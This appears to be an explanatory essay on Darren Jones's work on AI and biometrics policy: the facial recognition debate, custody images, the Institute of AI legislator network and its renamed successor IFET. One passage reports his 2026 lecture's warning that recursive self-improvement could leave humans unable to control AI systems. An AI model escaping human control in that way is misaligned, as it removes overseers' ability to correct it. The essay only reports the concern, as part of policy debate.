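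Hurd had told MPs in February that both main forces had commissioned independent reviews, according to Parallel Parliament's *Identification of Criminals* (2019). The Metropolitan Police's reviewers, from the University of Essex, reported that July. They could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct and doubted that the trials would survive a legal challenge.

### Was there a legal gap?

Jones said in the debate that specific laws governed the police's use of DNA and fingerprints, but none governed facial recognition. Forces were relying on statutes such as the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which long predated the technology. He asked for a legal framework, common rules for trials and a new biometrics strategy. The government had published its strategy in 2018, five years late, and Jones thought it was little more than a "literature review" of what was already happening.

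In Parallel Parliament's *Facial Recognition and the Biometrics Strategy Debate* (2019), Hurd replied that police had broad powers under common law (law developed through judges' decisions) and had to use them in line with human rights and data protection law. Forces would assess the privacy risks of each use, and a new board including three independent commissioners would oversee pilots. But he accepted that some of the oversight was "not clear enough" and promised an update that summer. He did not promise legislation, and a Home Office written answer the next day, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2019), said only that the department was considering options.

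Jones's claim that there were "no legal bases" was too strong, as a court case soon showed. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whose face South Wales Police had scanned, challenged the force with Liberty's support. He lost in the High Court in September 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. The judges accepted that police had the power to use live facial recognition, but found the force's use of it unlawful because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watch list and where to place the cameras. The force had also not done enough to check whether the software was biased. Hurd was right that the power existed, and Jones was right that the rules were inadequate. But the court did not say that only a new Act could fix this, and police responded with more detailed guidance.

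The debate also covered custody images, the photographs that police take of people they arrest. The High Court ruled in 2012 that keeping pictures of people who were never convicted, under the policy of the time, was unlawful. Five years later the Home Office let such people ask for deletion, but few knew that they could. Jones said that if Facebook could recognise him in a photograph, the government ought to be able to find and delete pictures of innocent people automatically. Hurd explained that this was difficult because the police needed to know the outcome of each person's case, not whose face was in the picture, and several million images had no reliable link to an arrest record. Staff would have to review them by hand or delete them in bulk, which would have been quick but would also have removed pictures of people with convictions.

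Jones then introduced a private member's bill (one from a backbencher rather than a minister) on forensics and biometrics, which he promoted in a *New Statesman* article (Jones, 2020). The bill became law in 2021 and gave the forensic science regulator legal powers, but the final Act contains nothing on biometrics.

In July 2025 the government, by then Labour, told the House of Lords that existing laws governed police facial recognition but that it was still considering "whether further legal clarity is needed", according to Westminster Brief's *Police* (2025). From that December into February 2026, the Home Office consulted on a dedicated legal framework. Without new legislation, police still depend on the mixture of common law, general statutes and guidance that Hurd defended in 2019.

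### The argument outside the committee rooms

One of the two main arguments Jones made in his articles and interviews was that people cannot judge technology if nobody has shown them how it works. "We haven't had a public debate about the ethics of algorithms," he said in The Bristol Cable's *Artificial intelligence, robots, and the future of society*, an interview from spring 2018, when the Data Protection Bill was still before Parliament. He worried that police officers would habitually do whatever an algorithm suggested and that this would still count as human involvement, making the legal protection against automated decisions ineffective. He wanted an independent body to examine the data and test the decisions, because ordinary people cannot.

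He applied the same idea to social media in the Commons on 7 February 2019, when MPs debated the Science and Technology Committee's report on young people's health. Researchers could not establish how much harm social media did, partly because the companies held the data. Jones argued that in other regulated industries it was "perfectly normal" for a regulator to see data and assess harm to consumers (Parallel Parliament, *Social Media and Screen Use*, 2019). He called this an incremental change. Parliament did not give Ofcom, the communications regulator, powers to demand such information from social media companies until the Online Safety Act of 2023.

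He also argued that Parliament moves more slowly than technology. In *Technology is changing the rules of our society*, Jones and Rowley (2018) warned that private companies were setting the rules while legislators failed to make laws. According to Decision Marketing's *‘Inadequate’ Data Protection Bill is ‘already out of date’*, Jones had already called the bill out of date in a blog post written as it completed its passage.

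This is true, but slow lawmaking explains only some of his examples. Jones told the Cable that hardly anyone had attended the Data Protection Bill's second reading, and the bill committee finished its work early. MPs had time to debate algorithms and mostly did not use it. With custody images, a court had already settled the law but the Home Office and police were slow to act on it, so faster lawmaking would not have fixed the police databases.

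### From 2018 to 2026

Jones returned to AI in a lecture on 30 November 2026, four months after he left the government. *A modern Britain* (Jones, 2026), an abridged version of the lecture, lists AI, climate change and defence as three forces that would shape the next decade. Jones warned about "rogue AI", cyber-attacks and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors and humans might lose control of them. This is the clearest difference from his work in 2018 and 2019, when he worried about people and institutions using algorithms badly. He expected loss of control to become a major subject of debate in 2027, but spent most of the lecture on the economy.

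Jones was already concerned about jobs in 2018, when he told the Cable about robotic arms replacing workers who used drills at an aerospace factory in Bristol, and about the threat of driverless vehicles to logistics jobs in Avonmouth, in his constituency. He wanted employers to tell him about investment plans early enough to prepare workers. By 2026 he was citing estimates from the Windfall Trust, an organisation that studies the economic effects of AI, that AI could affect between one and seven million British workers.

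Jones's new argument was that the government would lose income tax and pay more in benefits if AI agents replaced workers. He put the cost at up to £50 billion in lost tax and up to £20 billion in extra welfare spending, and compared the total with the defence budget. Both figures are upper limits, so £70 billion is a worst case rather than a forecast. He also feared that profits would go to American companies and that Britain would tax less of the wealth it produced. This extends his 2018 complaint that the NHS had given DeepMind patient records without securing any revenue in return.

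In the 2026 lecture, Jones still rejected both stopping AI and leaving it to the market, much as he had supported AI adoption in 2018 while asking for an ethics board. The lecture's passage on AI does not mention bias, consent or facial recognition, and its proposals are less specific than his new clause 17 of 2018, which included a board, a code and fines. He wanted a transition that was "pro-worker, not anti-worker", but did not name a tax or a law that would produce one.

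## The Institute of AI, a network of legislators from many countries

On 2 September 2019, Jones emailed legislators abroad who had shown interest in an international delegation on AI regulation. The Danish parliament published the email, *Institute of AI Legislators Network* (2019), among its committee papers. Jones reported interest from 30 countries. The Institute of AI was signing partnership agreements with the OECD, which compares and coordinates policy among mostly rich countries, and with the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings. He planned a UK conference in 2020, and his team was still looking for donors and business sponsors to pay for flights. In the meantime he offered a WhatsApp group, because one had worked well for a Commonwealth network against modern slavery he belonged to. He also wanted regional champions to join the advisory board and promote the Institute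 in their regions.

Most public information about the network comes from its own announcements. Jones's email is more useful because he wrote it before anyone knew which plans would work.

### Who founded it and who paid for it

The Institute was five months old when Jones wrote. "Institute of AI" was the trading name of the Office for the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Limited, which, despite its name, was a private company with no regulatory powers. According to Companies House's *Office for the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Limited*, it was formed on 9 April 2019 and was limited by guarantee, a legal form without shareholders that is common among non-profit bodies.

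Jones signed the email as "Executive Chairman", a title that usually means running an organisation day to day. His register entry on TheyWorkForYou lists a smaller role, unpaid chairman of the advisory board, from 1 May 2019. He was never a director of the company. Companies House lists only one officer, Emma Wright, a lawyer who was a director from the first day and so was legally responsible for the company.

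Accounts of who founded the network also vary. EqualAI's *MP Darren Jones*, the notes to a podcast interview, calls him the founding chair, and the network's own announcements sometimes call him its founder. But IFET's *Samantha Niblett MP Appointed as New Chair*, published under the network's later name, the Interparliamentary Forum on Emerging Technologies, calls Jones, Wright and Fran O'Leary co-founders. "Co-founder" is probably the fairest description of Jones.

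Wright was a government policy adviser before she became a technology and telecoms lawyer. *Kemp Little partner Emma Wright wins the 2018 TechWomen100 Awards* (Wright, 2018) shows that she was a partner at Kemp Little in December 2018. Jones did paid consultancy for the same firm until October 2020, which may be how they began working together. She later led the technology group at Harbottle & Lewis, another London firm, whose *Emma Wright* told potential clients about her "growing reputation in AI and emerging tech regulation" as the Institute's counsel and director. She is now a partner at Crowell & Moring, where she advises companies on AI, privacy and telecoms rules.

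The Institute was therefore good for Wright's legal practice, and her clients had an interest in the laws that its members might write. There is no evidence that she used it to lobby for them, but this overlap makes it more important to know who funded the Institute, which is unclear. Jones's email names no donors or sponsors, and neither does his register entry for the Institute, though MPs do not normally have to register donations to a separate organisation. The Institute may not have needed much money, since online meetings cost very little.

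### Why legislators would want a network

Technology companies sell the same systems in many countries, but each parliament usually takes its own evidence and writes its own law. Few legislators have staff who know the subject. A legislator considering a ban on facial recognition in 2019 could have learned a lot from San Francisco, which stopped its police from using the technology that May, but they would have needed to know whom to ask.

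Jones also thought legislators started looking at new technology too late. He told EqualAI's podcast that they should "horizon scan", meaning understand it early enough for the law to require safety in its design, so that companies would not have to add protections to finished products. A network can help with this because problems do not reach every country at the same time.

According to *Institute of AI*, a World Economic Forum page about the partnership, the Institute mainly held roundtables for legislators and shared its analysis of regulatory trends with them. It also published profiles of members, including the Spanish MEP Lina Gálvez, and interviews with experts.

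There is little outside evidence that the roundtables took place, but some of it is on Lina Gálvez's website. Her *Institute of AI Speaker Briefing* (2020) dates one roundtable to 21 September 2020. That roundtable was about geopolitics and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets technical standards for communications. The invitation on her agenda included a question about whether participants expected a "balkanisation" of AI, with different regions adopting incompatible approaches. The Institute held two roundtables on the subject and reported afterwards, in *Legislator Roundtable: Geopolitics and AI*, that legislators were keen to work across borders, but it did not say what they had agreed to do.

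A later meeting covered facial recognition, the subject of Jones's Westminster Hall debate. The Institute of AI's *Legislator Roundtable: Facial Recognition* lists participants from seven countries and the European Parliament. They discussed outright bans and a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve medicines before companies can sell them. They also asked what would happen if the technology became completely accurate. Correcting the software's errors with minorities could mean collecting more pictures of them and watching them more closely. This was a useful addition to the Westminster debate, which had concentrated on poor accuracy and missing rules.

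In 2021, legislators from 15 countries discussed vaccine passports with Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. According to *Legislator Roundtable: Vaccine Passports*, they wanted to know whether the science supported the passports and whether they would increase discrimination. They also wanted systems that worked across borders. The subject suited an international network because a certificate is of little use to a traveller whose destination country cannot read it.

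Other meetings were more like briefings. Poppy Wood of Reset Tech, which campaigns for regulation of online platforms, compared the online safety rules of the UK, Ireland, Germany, Australia, Canada and the EU. *Legislator Roundtable with Reset Tech* lists participants from only six places, including Taiwan and Slovakia. A March 2023 meeting with Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, drew legislators from 16 countries. IFET's *Legislator Roundtable with ITU* (2023) lists Botswana, the Gambia, Ghana and Tanzania among them, so participation was not limited to rich countries.

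### What became of the plans of 2019

The 2020 conference does not appear to have taken place. Covid-19 stopped most international travel from that March, and the network's reports describe roundtables instead. This may have helped some members, since legislators can join an online meeting without finding a sponsor for the flight. But a single discussion is less likely than several days together to produce lasting contacts or a shared text.

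The Institute extended its partnership with the World Economic Forum by joining the Global AI Action Alliance, which the Forum launched in January 2021. The Alliance brought together companies, governments, charities and universities to promote responsible AI. Jones said in the Institute's announcement, *IoAI announces collaboration with WEF on Global AI Action Alliance*, that the Institute's role would be to make sure legislators understood the technology and could argue for its ethical use.

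It is harder to tell whether the network grew. *Emma Wright*, a London Tech Week speaker profile from 2023 or later, puts it at "over 30 countries", about the number that had expressed interest by September 2019. The highest attendance in the roundtable reports is 20 countries, at a meeting with the United Nations. These reports list the countries but rarely name the legislators, so a country could count as taking part because one backbencher had joined a call.

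Even a well-attended network could not have done much directly. Its members came as individuals and could not commit their parliaments to anything. A legislator who heard a good idea at a roundtable still needed a majority for it at home, and Jones knew from new clause 17 how difficult that was for an opposition MP. Governments negotiate treaties, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, was already working towards one on AI. The network probably came closest to a collective position with the formal submission to the UN that it promised in *Legislator Roundtable with the United Nations*, though it is unclear whether it sent one.

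### A new name and an agreement with UNESCO

On 29 November 2022, Wright told a UNESCO forum in Mexico on racism that the Institute would become the Interparliamentary Forum on Emerging Technologies (IFET). Jones explained in the Institute's announcement that members wanted to discuss other subjects besides AI, such as Web 3.0, the metaverse and cyber issues. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and AI soon became a major political subject. Within six months, Jones was speaking about AI in the Commons again.

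The old company closed on 13 December 2022. Jones's register entry calls IFET a not-for-profit organisation but does not name a new company behind it.

In July 2023, Jones signed a memorandum of understanding with Gabriela Ramos, a senior UNESCO official, at the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva. Such memorandums usually state an intention to cooperate and are not legally binding. IFET said it would help legislators put UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence into practice. The news page reporting this also links to a roundtable with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, which seems to have taken place soon afterwards. It is unclear who attended or what they discussed.

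UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. It sets out principles based on human rights, along with policies for governments to follow. UNESCO also developed two tools to go with it, one for checking how ready a country is for AI and one for assessing the ethical effects of a particular system. The Recommendation does not legally bind the governments that adopted it, so pressure from national parliaments could make a difference to whether they act on it.

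### The Commons debate of 22 May 2023

Jones had tried to apply that pressure himself two months before the Geneva agreement. He obtained an adjournment debate, a short end-of-day debate in which a backbencher raises a subject and a minister replies. He asked how the government was carrying out the commitments it had made in 2021. The House of Commons' *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (2023) contains the full text of the debate.

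The Recommendation was the first global standard on AI ethics, and he mistakenly told MPs that all 193 member states of the United Nations had adopted it. UNESCO also had 193 members, but they were not the same countries. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies were based, had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not rejoin until July 2023, so it had not adopted the Recommendation.

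Jones thought the Recommendation was not enough. He wanted Britain to bring together the US, Canada and, as far as possible, China to test the most advanced AI safely, and he doubted that existing international bodies could build the facilities for this. He also wanted new legislation. The government had decided in March to let existing regulators apply five general principles through guidance, but Jones said most regulators lacked the staff and expertise. He sorted AI by risk, much as the EU was doing. Booking a restaurant was low risk, work that could replace a junior solicitor was medium, and live facial recognition and help with building a bomb were high. Finally, he worried about fake videos of politicians before the coming election.

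Paul Scully, the technology minister, agreed that the risks needed international action. He cautioned Jones against claiming that ministers saw no need for legislation, since they were building on existing rules and testing new approaches first. On UNESCO, he listed work that matched the Recommendation's values, such as the Council of Europe negotiations and scholarships to make the AI workforce more diverse, but he did not name anything the government had done because of the Recommendation. Jones had also asked about the Hiroshima process, which the G7 countries had just begun for generative AI, but Scully described a separate agreement between Britain and Japan. He did not answer the question about fake videos.

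IFET's *Parliamentary Debate on AI Regulation & UNESCO's AI Ethics* (2023) adds that Jones called for the UK to host a global summit on AI safety. The official record of his speech contains no such request. He said he had written to ministers in April asking them to bring countries together, which may be the source of the claim. Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister, announced a summit on 7 June 2023, and the US and China both attended it at Bletchley Park that November. Jones's request was very similar and came at the right time, but AI companies and researchers were also lobbying the government, and nothing shows that his letter or speech was decisive.

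### Praise and the OECD claim

The strongest praise for the network came from Kay Firth-Butterfield, head of AI at the World Economic Forum, who chose Jones for a *Wired UK* list of innovators. The Institute of AI's *Darren Jones named in WiredUK list of innovators* quotes her calling the network "a vital resource for legislators around the world". She added that few people in AI policy were having as much impact. She knew the field well, but she was hardly an independent judge, because her employer was signing a partnership agreement with the Institute in September 2019. The quotation does not mention any law or decision that the network changed.

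A biography from the Ditchley Foundation, a host of policy discussions whose programme committee included Jones, calls him "a founder member of the OECD's AI Observatory". This is probably a confusion between two OECD projects. The Observatory is a website that collects data on AI and countries' AI policies. The OECD also has a parliamentary group on AI, and in the 2023 debate Jones described himself as a "parliamentary lead" in its parliamentary network on AI. The OECD's *Tim Clement-Jones*, a biography that the Liberal Democrat peer supplied, lists Clement-Jones as a founding member of that group. Jones may well have been one too, but the OECD does not seem to have confirmed this.

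The OECD calls its group, created in 2020, the first international network of legislators devoted to AI policy, though it dates the group to October 2019 on another page. Jones was recruiting members for the Institute by September 2019, so the Institute has a good claim to have started first. But the OECD had far more to offer, including its own researchers and regular contact with governments.

A bill, an amendment or even a question that a legislator credited to one of the roundtables would be better evidence of influence, but the network's reports do not give an example. The reports do show that it attracted senior speakers from the UN and the ITU, which is impressive for such a small organisation.

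### After Jones

Jones stepped down as chair in July 2024 when he became a Treasury minister. Samantha Niblett, who had just won South Derbyshire for Labour after a career in data and technology, replaced him. Both chairs have been Labour MPs, although the network presented itself as cross-party.

It is unclear how active IFET is in 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Emma Wright*, which lists awards from 2026, still describes Wright as IFET's co-founder and director. That suggests the organisation still exists, but not that it still holds roundtables. The World Economic Forum's page still uses the name the network gave up in 2022.

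Larger institutions now bring legislators together to discuss AI. In November 2025, more than 200 parliamentarians and staff met in Kuala Lumpur, according to a report by the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament. The UN's development agency and two long-established associations of parliaments organised the meeting. The following month, the Council of Europe's assembly and the UK Parliament held another conference in the House of Commons, according to the OSCE PA, an assembly of legislators from Europe, Central Asia and North America. The OECD re-established its own parliamentary group in 2026.
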